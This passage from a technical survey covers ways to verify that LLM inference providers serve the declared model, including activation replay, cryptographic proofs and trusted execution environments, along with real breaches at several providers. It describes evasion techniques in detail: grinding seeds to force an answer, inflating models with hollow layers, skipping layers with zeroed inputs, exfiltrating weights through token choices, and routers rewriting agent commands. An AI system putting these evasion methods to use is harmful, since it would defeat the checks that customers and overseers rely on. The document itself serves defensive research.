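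Activation-DiFR, the second method in *DiFR*, is more sensitive. The provider and verifier each compress their activations into a few numbers using the same random matrix, which approximately preserves distances, and the verifier measures the distance between the two results. The method detected 4-bit weights from two tokens with an AUC above 0.999. To detect an 8-bit cache as accurately as TOPLOC, it needed 25–75% less data.

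### Consistent text is not always sampled text

A matching fingerprint shows that running the declared model on this text produces these activations, but not that the model generated the text. A provider can write an answer with a small model, run the finished answer through the declared model once, and send a valid fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

Karvonen and colleagues seem too optimistic when they reply that the cheater can save little money because it still has to run the declared model. The cheater runs that model only in prefill, and if prefill is three to five times as efficient as generation, the cost of producing an answer could fall by more than half, even after paying for the small model. An attacker who wants to change what the answer says may not care about cost. Such an attacker could rewrite a command and then compute a valid fingerprint for it.

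Token-DiFR closes most of this gap, because the small model's text would often differ from what the declared model would have sampled with that seed. But whoever picks the seed gains some control over the answer. If the model answers "no" with probability 0.4, an attacker who wants that answer can try seeds until one produces it, which takes 2.5 attempts on average, and the result passes every check. The seed must therefore come from the customer or from a source that the provider can't influence.

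### Limiting the theft of weights

Replay can also help protect a developer from an intruder who steals the model's weights by encoding them in the wording of a compromised server's answers. Rinberg and colleagues propose logging every request, answer and seed, and having a separate server replay a random sample.

The bound comes from counting the tokens the verifier would accept at each position. If there are $n$, the intruder can hide at most $\log_2 n$ bits there without risking detection. That is zero bits when only one token is acceptable and one bit when two are. With a free choice from the whole vocabulary, the intruder could hide about 16 bits per token.

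In tests with 500 ordinary prompts on Qwen3-30B-A3B, replay reduced the information that could leak to less than 0.5% of that maximum, or about 0.08 bits per token, so theft would take more than 200 times as long. If a company sends out a terabyte of text a day, stealing a one-terabyte model undetected would take over 200 days instead of one.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain, because it is below 0.01 in the abstract but 0.01%, a hundred times lower, in the list of contributions. At the higher rate, the system could flag about five tokens in an honest 500-token answer. An intruder who accepts the risk of detection can steal data faster. An intruder could also search for prompts that produce more near ties, but Rinberg and colleagues do not determine how much this would help. The bound assumes that the logs are complete, that the intruder cannot predict which answers will be checked, and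 that data has no other way to leave the building.

A customer who wants to check the provider would like to choose the seed, but an outside accomplice could use the same freedom to help the theft. Rinberg and colleagues suggest combining each seed with a secret key held on a trusted system. This prevents the accomplice from predicting the random numbers, but it also prevents a customer without the key from reproducing them.

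### Who can act as the verifier

Anyone with suitable hardware can replay answers from an open-weight model. For a closed model, the verifier must be the developer or somebody the developer trusts with the weights. Zhou and colleagues found that customers acting alone can't adopt any cryptographic or hardware protection against the provider, and replay has the same limitation for closed models.

A developer can still check its own servers. An intruder would then have to compromise the verification server too, and Rinberg and colleagues point out that this server can be slow, simple and almost cut off from the network. They suggest using several verification servers run by separate teams. These checks protect the developer from intruders and could have helped Anthropic find its 2025 faults sooner, but customers still have to trust what the developer tells them.

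An outside auditor who holds the weights would give customers better evidence, as long as the auditor is independent. An auditor who colludes with the provider can approve answers without checking them, or reveal in advance which requests will be checked so that the provider serves those honestly. Replay does not protect against such collusion. If the model is open-weight, a customer who has kept the prompt, answer, seed and settings can ask someone else to repeat the check, but if it is closed, only another auditor with the weights can repeat it.

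The need for records also conflicts with privacy. Prime Intellect kept no request logs, so it had nothing to replay, while Together AI stored prompts and an intruder stole them. Customers can avoid a central log by keeping their own records and submitting only the answers they want checked. But a customer could search for prompts on which an honest provider's hardware gives unusually unstable results, as Ong and colleagues warn, and then accuse that provider of cheating.

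Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the developer keep two ledgers of commitments, which are short values that bind the developer to particular data without revealing it. One ledger would cover the model files and the other the logged requests and answers. Other systems would keep copies of the values they had seen, so an attacker would have to alter many systems at once to hide a change. An outside auditor who could see these ledgers could detect a verifier who had used different weights or altered records. The auditor would still need the weights, and a commitment doesn't show that the file is the model the developer tested and advertised. To show that, outside evaluators would have to run their tests on the same committed file.

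## Third approach: have the provider prove the computation mathematically

Replaying an answer requires the weights, so customers of a closed model have to trust an auditor who holds them. A cryptographic proof removes the need for that auditor. The provider sends mathematical evidence that the declared model produced the answer, and anyone can check it on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. Instead of trusting the provider or the maker of its chips, customers rely only on the checking software and on standard cryptographic assumptions, such as that nobody can find two files with the same hash. The main drawback is the extra work for the provider. In *Hollow-LLM Attack*, Gong, Liu and Li (2026) wrote that they knew of no company that sold such proofs with live inference.

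### Commit, compute, prove, verify

1. The provider publishes the model's architecture (the number, size and arrangement of its layers) and a commitment to its weights. To make the commitment, it can divide the weights into pieces, mix random data into each piece, hash the pieces, and then hash the hashes in pairs until only one is left, called the root. Changing any weight would change the root. The provider can later prove that one of a billion pieces belongs to the root by revealing about 30 other hashes.
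2. The provider runs the model on the customer's request.
3. It computes a proof from the weights and the intermediate results.
4. The customer's software takes the architecture, the commitment, the request, the answer and the proof, and accepts or rejects.

The proof itself could leak the weights. In a zero-knowledge proof, the provider adds random numbers that mask everything it reveals but don't affect the outcome of the checks, so the customer learns only that the claim is true.

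### Why checking can be cheaper than recomputing

Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices. Suppose the provider claims that $AB = C$, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Recomputing the product takes about 69 billion multiplications. A verifier can instead pick a random list of numbers $r$ and check that

$$A(Br) = Cr,$$

which takes about 50 million. If any entry of $C$ is wrong, the two sides almost always differ, because the provider didn't know $r$ when it chose $C$.

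The verifier in this example still needs the matrices. Modern proof systems avoid this by having the provider commit to each matrix as a polynomial. A procedure called sumcheck, published in 1992, reduces a claim about a huge sum to a claim about the value of a polynomial at one random point. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. The provider then proves the committed polynomial's value at that point. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a false claim about the sum would almost certainly fail.

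The random choices must come after the commitment. To avoid a live exchange with every customer, the provider usually derives them by hashing everything it has committed to so far. A cheating provider can then change something irrelevant, get new random choices and try again, so designers have to make cheating unlikely to succeed even after an enormous number of attempts.

### Why softmax and floating point are difficult

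Proof systems work with whole numbers that wrap round at some prime, as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12. Addition and multiplication fit this arithmetic well, but softmax and normalization are harder to prove. Softmax turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1, which requires exponentials and division. Normalization rescales activations between layers, which typically requires a square root. The usual solution is a lookup, in which the provider states the result and proves that it appears next to the right input in a public table. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) counts about 700 billion lookups for one text of 16,384 tokens on a model with 32 billion parameters.

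Wrapping could also let a dishonest provider pass the check with a false result, because a sum larger than the prime would wrap round to a small number. The prime in Sable, Solberg's proof system, is about 2.1 billion, and a softmax sum over a million tokens can reach half of that. The system therefore has to guarantee that no sum exceeds the prime.

Floating point is a more basic obstacle, because a proof needs a function with exactly one right answer and honest servers round differently. Most systems replace the model with an integer version, which the provider then has to serve. With Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the most likely next token matched the original model's at only 86.3% of positions. The loss in quality is probably smaller than this suggests, since two Qwen3 models stayed within 1.7 points of their original scores on MMLU and a set of school maths problems. Still, customers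 don't get the exact model that the developer released and tested.

### From 13 billion parameters to 400 billion

zkLLM, published by Sun, Li and Zhang in 2024, was the first of these systems to reach models of a useful size. It introduced a new method for table lookups and a special protocol for attention. It proved inference for models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with proofs of around 200 kilobytes. On Llama 2 13B a proof took 803 seconds, while *TensorCommitments* reports 10.2 seconds for ordinary inference with that model. The proof therefore took roughly 80 times as long, if the two tests used similar amounts of text.

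Sable, from November 2026, is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per parameter and token. On a single graphics processor, it proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. Proving the tokens still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing them with Solberg's own engine.

Anthropic's FlashProve handles a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses 16.15 billion of them for each token. According to Solberg, one H100 proves about 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 texts, so a batch with 1,024 tokens per text takes nearly four minutes. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that the proving time per processor is 71–93 times what an optimised server needs to read the same text.

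By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the most likely one to follow the text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser rule. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cuts short still passes. A Sable proof covers every token, the sampling and the point at which the model stopped. FlashProve hides the weights, but Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 of them.

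### Committing to activations and checking a sample

*TensorCommitments*, from February 2026, requires far less computation because it proves much less. The provider fits polynomials through the activations of every layer and sends the verifier a commitment to them. After receiving it, the verifier chooses which layers and entries to inspect. The provider reveals those entries with short proofs that they match the commitment, and the verifier recomputes them from their inputs and the model's weights, allowing for a small numerical error.

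On Llama 2 13B, this added 0.1 seconds (0.97%) to a 10.2-second inference. Checking took 12 milliseconds without a graphics processor, compared with about four seconds for zkLLM. The provider's overhead stayed below 1% on newer Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 14 billion parameters. The method detected 95–96% of the attacks in the main tests. In a separate test of ways a provider could save money, it detected 90% of 4-bit copies and 99% of cases with skipped layers.

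The commitment alone shows only that the provider hasn't changed the numbers since sending it. Evidence that the declared model produced them comes from the sampled checks. Suppose the provider tampers with one layer, the verifier selects that layer with probability $p$, a share $\rho$ of its entries is wrong, and the verifier samples $k$ entries. Then

$$\Pr[\text{accept}] \le 1 - p\,\big[1-(1-\rho)^k\big],$$

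plus a negligible term for breaking the cryptography. If $p$ is 0.5 and the verifier samples 20 entries, a provider with 10% of the entries wrong could pass up to 56% of the time. With 1% wrong, the limit rises to 91%. When attackers knew how the verifier chose its layers, 4–11% of attacks changed the output and escaped.

The verifier needs the weights, so the method doesn't help customers of a closed model. It also depends on a one-time setup that creates secret numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs, so customers have to trust whoever ran the setup.

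### Proving what the server really computed

FlashProve-Next is an attempt to prove ordinary floating-point inference on a closed model. The server runs its usual engine while added software records the inputs and outputs of each matrix multiplication and attention step. After the answer is finished, the provider commits to this record, called a trace, and proves that a random sample of the steps is correct.

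Each sampled step starts from the server's own recorded inputs, so rounding differences can't build up from one layer to the next. The proof computes the correct result and a limit on how far rounding could move an honest server's result from it. This limit has to depend on the inputs. For example, adding 1,002 and −1,001 gives 1, but storing the first number in a common 16-bit format changes that number by 2, which is twice the size of the answer. A fixed percentage tolerance would either reject an honest server's result in such cases or accept errors that are far too large elsewhere.

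Song found no false rejections in 1.85 million matrix-multiplication and expert blocks from five models. In an earlier test, a default setting in PyTorch, a standard software library, had produced errors up to 39 times the limit. Song changed that setting and computed the final scores more precisely, which slowed the server by 1–3%. The limits are still tight enough to detect quantization. When Song simulated a provider that stored the same weights in 8 bits, every affected matrix multiplication exceeded its limit, typically by a factor of at least 55. Outside tests that compared text had rarely detected such a copy.

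Proving is still slow, even for tiny models. With Qwen3-0.6B, a full proof took 65 minutes for an answer the model generated in 3.8 seconds. A newer version with about half as many samples took nine and a half minutes, roughly 103 times as long as inference, and the proof took 11 seconds to check. (The 10.1 milliseconds in the abstract comes from a small reference circuit.) Song therefore suggests that providers commit to every answer but prove only about 1% of them.

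| System | Model tested | Time to prove | Data sent to the verifier | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 s | about 200 KB | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | about 221 s for 24 texts | 18.8 MB per request | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | No |
| TensorCommitments | 13 billion | 0.1 s | 880 bytes | No |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | 570 s | 8 MiB | By design, but the proof of this is incomplete |

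The systems ran on different hardware and proved different claims, so their times are only roughly comparable. Song also proved answers from a model with 4 billion parameters, but with six samples, far too few for the full guarantee. The experiment on a 30-billion-parameter model used public weights and didn't connect the checked computation to the answer served.

### What the error thresholds leave open

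An accepted FlashProve-Next proof shows that the provider has a trace that fits the committed weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, and that this trace leads to the answer the customer received. It also shows that the share of computation outside the rounding limits and the share of tokens that break the sampling rule are both below public thresholds. It doesn't show which machine did the computation. A provider could create the trace afterwards, but Song argues that this would take at least as many resources as honest inference.

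Both thresholds are 50% by default. The system draws 105 samples from each of three pools, which cover reading the prompt, computing the answer and choosing its tokens. If half of a pool is bad, the chance that all 105 samples are good is $0.5^{105}$. Even after $2^{64}$ attempts, the provider's chance of success would be less than one in a trillion. Lowering the thresholds to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work.

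According to Song, a provider could skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. This seems too pessimistic about cheating on that scale, because the provider passes only if every sampled item is correct. A provider with 49% of its tokens wrong would pass all 105 checks about twice in $10^{31}$ attempts.

Small changes are the more serious weakness. If the provider changes one token in a 500-token answer, 105 random checks miss it 81% of the time, and a provider who fails the checks can usually try again with new random choices. The version with fewer samples prevents retries by using a random seed from outside, but it checks only 51 tokens, so it would miss the change 90% of the time. One token can be enough to alter a command for a coding agent. The proof is therefore much better at detecting a provider who cuts costs than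 one who sabotages a particular answer, and Song lists small tampering with the output among the things the system doesn't protect against.

This approach protects better against undisclosed changes to hidden prompts, because every proof checks the committed configuration directly. If a company made an edit like the one to Grok's prompt, it would have to publish a new model identifier or its proofs would fail. Customers could see that something had changed, but not what the change was.

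A provider also still has some ways to skip computation. In early tests, a simulated provider skipped every second layer and recorded zeros as the inputs to the missing steps. Those steps passed because anything multiplied by zero is zero. The provider saved 38% of the computation, but the system counted only 0.01% as wrong. Song fixed this by also checking the steps that supply each sampled step's inputs, up to three levels back. A provider can still get past this check by zeroing the prompt's activations above an early layer. In Song's example, doing this above layer 6 of 80 removes 92% of the prompt's computation, while the system counts about 4% as bad. Nobody has measured how this affects the quality of the answers. Song considers the attack exotic and leaves it out of scope, because checking all the way back would multiply the amount of checking by roughly the number of layers.

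### A valid proof for a hollow model

Even a provider that proves every step can declare a model that is easier to compute than it looks. Gong and colleagues show that a provider can declare a large architecture and commit to weights that make much of it do nothing. Each layer of a language model adds its result to its input, so a layer whose weights make that result zero passes its input through unchanged. The provider can skip that layer when answering customers and still prove, truthfully, that the full declared model gives the same answer. It can do the same with width by filling a wider model with copies of a narrower one.

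Gong and colleagues tested this with a small model that had 6 layers and a width of 512, but they declared 12 layers and a width of 1,024. The proofs passed, the answers were the same as the small model's, and serving took no longer than before. A model that actually had the declared size took 3.1 times as long to generate each token.

The proof correctly establishes that the committed weights produced the answer, but customers may wrongly conclude that the provider did as much work as the architecture suggests. The attack doesn't apply to open-weight models, because customers can compare the commitment with the published file. The attack saves the provider money only if proofs are rare. Proving the inflated model took 4.8 times as long as proving the small one, and proving costs far more than inference, so a provider who had to prove every answer would lose money by inflating the model.

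As a remedy, Gong and colleagues suggest that providers also prove facts about the structure of the weights, for example that certain matrices are not all zeros. They don't think this is enough, because it adds considerable overhead and an attacker could find non-zero weights that are just as easy to compute with. They also suggest using trusted hardware and testing the model's behaviour by surprise during audits, but neither fully solves the problem.

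Customers could avoid much of the problem by paying for measured ability instead of size. If independent evaluators test the committed model, a hollow model will score no better than the small model inside it. The reviewers who accepted the paper made the related point that users often judge models by their answers and may not care how many parameters they have. Song takes a similar position. FlashProve-Next is designed to hide the architecture, although it doesn't yet do so fully. Customers rely on the developer's official identifier and published measurements.

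### Billing for tokens the customer can't see

Many services charge for reasoning they don't show. In one of Song's tests, the model wrote 116 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 10-token visible answer, so a customer paying by the token would have had to trust the provider for 92% of the output bill. A proof that covers only the visible answer can't show that such a bill is correct.

CoIn (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by counting the invisible reasoning tokens in commercial services. This is much narrower than proving inference, since a provider could bill correctly for tokens that came from the wrong model. FlashProve-Next covers both the inference and the count, because its traces include the hidden reasoning and its public statement includes the token counts that the service reports. But an exact count doesn't show that the reasoning was useful. A provider could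 commit to a hidden prompt that makes the model think at unnecessary length, and still bill correctly for every token.

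## Fourth approach: have the hardware certify which code ran

Mathematical proofs are slow because they have to cover every step of the computation being proved. A trusted execution environment (TEE) instead lets the customer check the program before it runs. A TEE is a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter, if it works as designed. The chip hashes the software that the provider loads there and signs the hash, producing an attestation. A customer who recognises the hash and trusts the chip can then accept the program's answers without checking each one.

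### Speed, closed weights and the whole program

Cai and colleagues measured the cost in 2025 by running Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100, with and without the TEE:

| Measure | Simultaneous requests | Without TEE | With TEE | Cost of the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second, all requests | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
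| Tokens per second, all requests | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |

They consider the last row the most important for providers, who charge by the token and serve many customers at once. That row may understate the overhead. Sixty-four requests together produced only about eight times as many tokens per second as one request, which is low for this chip and a model this small. Something other than the TEE probably limited both runs and hid part of the TEE's overhead. The test also used a single processor, while large models need several, and the data passing between them needs protection too. But even a 15% overhead would be tiny compared with that of full mathematical proofs, which take at least 40 times as long as inference.

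A TEE also covers more of the serving stack. The chat template, tokenizer, sampler and stopping rule can all run inside it alongside the matrix arithmetic. The code can use ordinary floating-point operations, and rounding differences don't matter because nobody compares the result with another machine's.

The developer can keep the weights secret as well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design in which the developer stores the weights encrypted and a separate key server holds the key. The program in the TEE sends its attestation to the key server, which releases the key only to an approved program. The cloud company that owns the machine therefore never sees the weights. But an intruder who takes over the developer's cloud account could rewrite the key server's rules for releasing the key and decrypt the weights elsewhere.

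Most of the computation happens on a graphics processor, so the protection has to cover it too. The H100 has its own TEE. An operator can also connect an accelerator that lacks a TEE to one on the main processor, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure, because data travels between the two unencrypted.

### From the chip to the customer

The customer's confidence depends on a chain of five links:

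1. When the protected machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads, called the measurement.
2. The chip signs the measurement with a key that the chip's maker has certified.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of a published build.
4. The program in the TEE creates an encryption key and puts it in the attestation, so the customer can encrypt a prompt for that program alone.
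5. The provider adds its builds and attestations to a public log, so auditors can check later what ran on a given day.

*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows how links like these fail in practice. WhatsApp uses TEEs to summarise encrypted messages. Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them serious.

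The first link holds only if the measurement includes everything that can change the program's behaviour. WhatsApp's system read a configuration file after taking the measurement, so an insider at Meta could have used it to load malicious code while the attestation stayed valid. The measurement also left out tables that describe the hardware to the operating system, and false tables could have exposed the protected memory. Meta now restricts what the configuration file may contain and verifies the tables at start-up. A system prompt or chat template in an unmeasured file would have the same weakness, because the provider could edit it without changing the attestation.

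At the second link, the customer has to trust the chip's maker, its firmware and the secrecy of its signing keys. Old firmware has known flaws, so the customer's software must also check the firmware version. WhatsApp's software used to accept the version that the firmware reported, which compromised firmware could have falsified. The software now reads the version from a certificate signed by AMD.

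The comparison at the third link is only as trustworthy as the published build. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* notes that attestation proves the identity of code but not that the code is harmless. Someone has to audit the source and then confirm that the program was built from it. For this, Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a reproducible build, in which different parties compile the same source and get identical files. If only one party controls the build, the others can't rule out that it added something.

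Reproducible builds are still hard to achieve. Trail of Bits found that outsiders could not fully reproduce Meta's builds. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google builds the firmware for its cloud TEEs with proprietary tools and that nobody outside the company has managed to rebuild it.

The customer's checking software can also have flaws. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-4820* (2026) describes a flaw, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, in a Phala library that checks Intel attestations. The library did not verify one of the signatures in the chain, so it could have accepted a forged attestation.

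The fourth link requires a fresh attestation for each connection. WhatsApp's attestations originally contained nothing specific to the customer's session. An attacker who broke into one TEE could have copied its attestation and keys to a server anywhere, and customers' phones would have accepted that server indefinitely. Meta now includes a random number from each connection in the attestation.

The last link is an append-only log, which stops a provider from rewriting its history or showing different versions to different readers. The log doesn't prevent an attack, and it helps afterwards only if somebody reads the entries.

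Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly before launch, and deliberately left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits thinks the issues were faults in Meta's implementation and the TEE model is sound, which seems fair. But it also expects other companies to make the same subtle mistakes, and few customers could spot them.

### Which weights did the program load?

Even a perfect chain may not identify the model. The attested program in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design is a general-purpose loader, which receives the weights after it starts and can serve many models. If the provider gives it a smaller model, the measurement stays the same. The customer would know that the program kept the prompt confidential, but not which model processed it.

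To certify the model as well, the loader could hash the weights and include the result in the attestation, or accept only weights whose hash is part of the measured software. For an open-weight model, the customer can compare this hash with that of the developer's published file. For a closed model, the hash has the same limits as the commitment in a mathematical proof. Customers could tell that the company had changed the file, but not what was in it.

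If the measurement also covers the configuration, including the system prompt, template, number format and sampling code, a secret edit like the one to Grok's prompt would change the measurement. An attestation that covers all of this supports the parts of the integrity claim about the model, its configuration and the sampling.

### Promises of privacy

Companies have adopted TEEs mainly to protect privacy. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that Apple, Google and Meta already run such systems, and mentions a lawsuit in which the New York Times obtained an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million user chats. A company couldn't hand over comparable records if it had no way to read its users' chats.

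Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for the user's device, was an early example. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises Apple's service and Google's similar one for relying on proprietary hardware and a closed ecosystem, which prevent others from adopting the design. It also finds design flaws in both services that could undermine their privacy.

OpenAI began testing "Private Inference" with a small group of customers on 25 November 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), the product is in alpha and has no published price. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as keeping prompts and responses encrypted inside "attested confidential environments" that OpenAI can't see into. This promise concerns who can read the data, so a customer who verified it would still need a separate commitment to know which weights, at what precision,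 produced an answer.

Some of the companies' other measures sound similar but serve different purposes. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that the company won't keep their prompts or answers after processing a request. That is a policy, which a TEE could help enforce. The same announcement previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to detect misuse that only becomes visible over several interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explains that the system would send OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. OpenAI said in *Our commitment to zero data retention* that it would publish a white paper on the system in September.

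Anthropic's 2025 white paper with Pattern Labs directly addresses inference in TEEs, but it sets out design principles and doesn't announce a service. In August 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic required business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days. In September, Anthropic announced that customers could store this data in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys, and receive automated warnings directly. This gives customers control over stored data, but it doesn't certify the computation.

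The safety measures exist because a provider that can't read prompts may fail to detect misuse. Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, argues on behalf of OpenAI that attestation and confidential computing can improve both safety and privacy. If so, customers have to recognise and trust the monitoring code as well.

Smaller providers such as NEAR AI and Phala come closer to certifying the model. They sell access to open-weight models running inside TEEs and publish much of their code. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) links to one of NEAR AI's public configuration files, whose name identifies the model (GLM 5.3 Flash) and the number format. A customer could compare the declared model and format with the attestation, provided the attestation also covers the weights. Break-ins at both companies became public in November 2026.

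### NEAR AI: a flaw inside the protected machine

On 8 November, the day the Prime Intellect swap began, an intruder was running code on one of NEAR AI's inference servers. The intruder had exploited a flaw in the SGLang engine, which ran inside the TEE. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have watched requests as that server processed them, including requests in confidential mode.

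The intruder then moved to other systems and downloaded the account details of about 100 users. They also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents that ran outside the TEE. Two customers' access keys were exposed in logs. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder reached stored conversations or uploaded files in Private Chat, a product it had already retired.

Miller dates the attack to 6–8 November and attributes it to two faults. NEAR AI had left an administrative function of SGLang without a password, and an error in its own proxy let outsiders reach it. The function updates a model's weights, so the attested software included a way to change the model after start-up.

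The hardware correctly attested to the software that NEAR AI had loaded, but that software contained the flaw. A customer who checked all five links would still have sent a prompt to the compromised server. NEAR AI reports no altered answers, but someone who can run code inside an inference engine may be able to change its weights, activations or output, and a measurement taken at start-up would not show the change.

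The company fixed the flaw on all its servers, replaced its credentials and reported the problem to the SGLang project. It also said it would now analyse the inference software as rigorously as the TEE. According to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026), by 10 November the company had still not said, among other things, which versions of SGLang were vulnerable or whether it had contacted everyone whose requests passed through the server. The browser maker Brave runs some chats with its Leo assistant in NEAR AI's TEEs, and NEAR AI had not said whether the server handled any of them.

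### Phala: a server in bypass mode

According to Miller, Phala was apparently one of the three unnamed providers that OpenRouter removed after the Dragos study. OpenRouter sent Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day in the month before 11 November, which was most of Phala's traffic, and has sent it none since.

The breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, so it did not use the TEE's protection. The intruder got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was also outside the TEE. Miller believes a properly used TEE would have stopped the theft. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases in which Phala's live traffic passed through software left in bypass mode.

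Customers are supposed to detect this by checking the attestation before they send anything. But most of Phala's customers came through OpenRouter, and a router that holds the prompt in plain text has to do the check for them. If it doesn't, they know only that the provider says it uses TEEs.

An earlier incident also began outside the protected machines. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) reports that on 1 June an attacker used a bug in the company's management interface to change other customers' protected machines. The attacker added a script that ran before the customer's own program and, according to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), may have read secrets after the machines decrypted them. Phala reversed the changes and told the affected customers to replace their machines and secrets.

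Miller notes that TEE providers seem overrepresented among the three companies OpenRouter removed, since one of the three used TEEs but TEE providers carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's tokens. This is weak evidence that TEEs make a provider less safe, because OpenRouter removed whole companies and the comparison should therefore use the share of companies that use TEEs. Even with that figure, one company out of three is too small a sample to show much.

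### What volunteer auditors missed

Anyone can inspect the software of NEAR AI and Phala, and several people did so before the breaches. An auditor downloads the attestation and looks for a place where the machine's operator could change which code runs, or what that code can access, without changing the attestation. According to Miller, the only professional audit of this software was by zkSecurity in 2025, and it covered dstack, a component that both providers use. Miller knows of no private inference provider that offers rewards for reporting flaws in it.

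The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has reviewed all of the dozens of software images that NEAR AI has released since July. In August it noted that SGLang's administrative functions required no password, and in September it added that only NEAR AI's proxy stood between them and the internet. But by its own account, teemoon missed both of the faults the intruder combined, which were the error in the proxy and the fact that one of the functions could run an intruder's code.

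A second flaw affected Venice, a service that resells private inference and advertises end-to-end encryption. The program in the TEE encrypts each answer with a key that arrives with the request, but this key travelled outside the encrypted part, and Venice's server rewrote it on every request. An insider at Venice, or an intruder on its servers, could have substituted another key and read the answers. The researcher KTibow, who reported the flaw in November, says Venice or Phala could also have inserted text into a conversation, which would break integrity as well as privacy.

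Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March without finding this. Miller did one of the reviews, and Juraj Bednar, who built software for using Venice's encryption, did two. Published code is worth having because it made both discoveries possible. But the four reviews were less reassuring than four independent checks would be, since reviewers who follow the same method can all overlook the same thing. Neither case required a new kind of attack on the hardware.

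### Attackers who can touch the machine

Someone with physical access to a server can attack the hardware itself. In autumn 2025, researchers published two such attacks, Battering RAM and Wiretap. Oasis, a blockchain company, explains that they exploited deterministic encryption in Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two widely used TEE technologies. With deterministic encryption, the same data can produce the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The attackers used this to extract the keys that sign attestations. Several blockchain networks, including Phala, had to make emergency upgrades. Oasis competes with these networks and was advertising that the attacks hadn't affected it, so it may exaggerate the contrast between itself and them.

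A stolen signing key is a more serious problem for verification than a stolen prompt. Whoever has the key can produce a valid attestation for software that never ran, and all later checks that depend on that attestation will still pass.

Another attack, TEE.fail, followed in October 2025 and worked on servers with the newer DDR5 memory. TEE.fail extracted keys from TDX, Intel's current technology, and showed that such keys could also undermine Nvidia's protection for graphics processors, making AI software appear to run in a TEE when it did not. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist attackers with physical access.

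That exclusion is reasonable for customers who fear an intruder on the network. But a provider that owns its servers can open them, so the chip makers have excluded the main threat for customers who suspect the provider itself.

It therefore matters where the machine is. A provider that rents servers from a large cloud company usually can't touch them, so it would need that company's help to carry out a physical attack. But proving a machine's location is difficult. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google Cloud's attestations contained no real endorsement from Google as the operator for either TDX or SEV-SNP. In a scheme called Proof of Cloud, witnesses confirm that a machine belongs to a cloud operator. Meta limits which processors WhatsApp trusts and publishes the identities of authorised machines in an outside log. Customers then depend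 on the cloud company or the witnesses as well as the chip maker.

### Routers that attest themselves

Even a sound TEE at the provider can't protect an answer after it leaves if a router can read and rewrite it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (June 2026) proposes putting a TEE in the router. Its system, AEGIS, requires nothing new from the provider.

Only the code that carries requests and answers, 851 lines in total, runs inside the TEE. Account selection, billing and other management run outside it, and the operator who runs them never sees the text. A small program on the customer's computer checks the attestation and sends the request only if the check succeeds. In some earlier designs, customers could check only after sending their text.

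The researchers tested four kinds of attack: rewriting a command, substituting a malicious software package, waiting for a trigger before tampering, and stealing credentials. All four worked on an ordinary router. AEGIS blocked them all and added about six milliseconds per request. Its small amount of code also makes it easier to audit. When the researchers planted ten violations of the security rules, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten, but the trial was very small and the researchers designed the violations themselves.

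The operator can still see the length and timing of messages and can make a request fail, but it can't make the customer accept an altered answer. AEGIS assumes that the hardware is sound and the provider is honest, so if customers had reached Prime Intellect through such a router during the November swap, they would still have received the substitute model's answers.

An operator whose router injects code has no reason to install AEGIS. The benefit depends on customers refusing to use routers without a valid attestation. Until they do, they can't distinguish an honest operator who lacks an attestation from a dishonest one.

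### Signed records of requests and answers

The provider can also protect delivery by signing what it received and returned. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes an extension to existing services that adds such a signature to each answer and leaves the rest of the reply unchanged.

Some routers add harmless fields such as tracking numbers, so the customer chooses whether the signature must cover the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. In the last case, the record also shows which of those fields were absent, so a router can't add one without detection.

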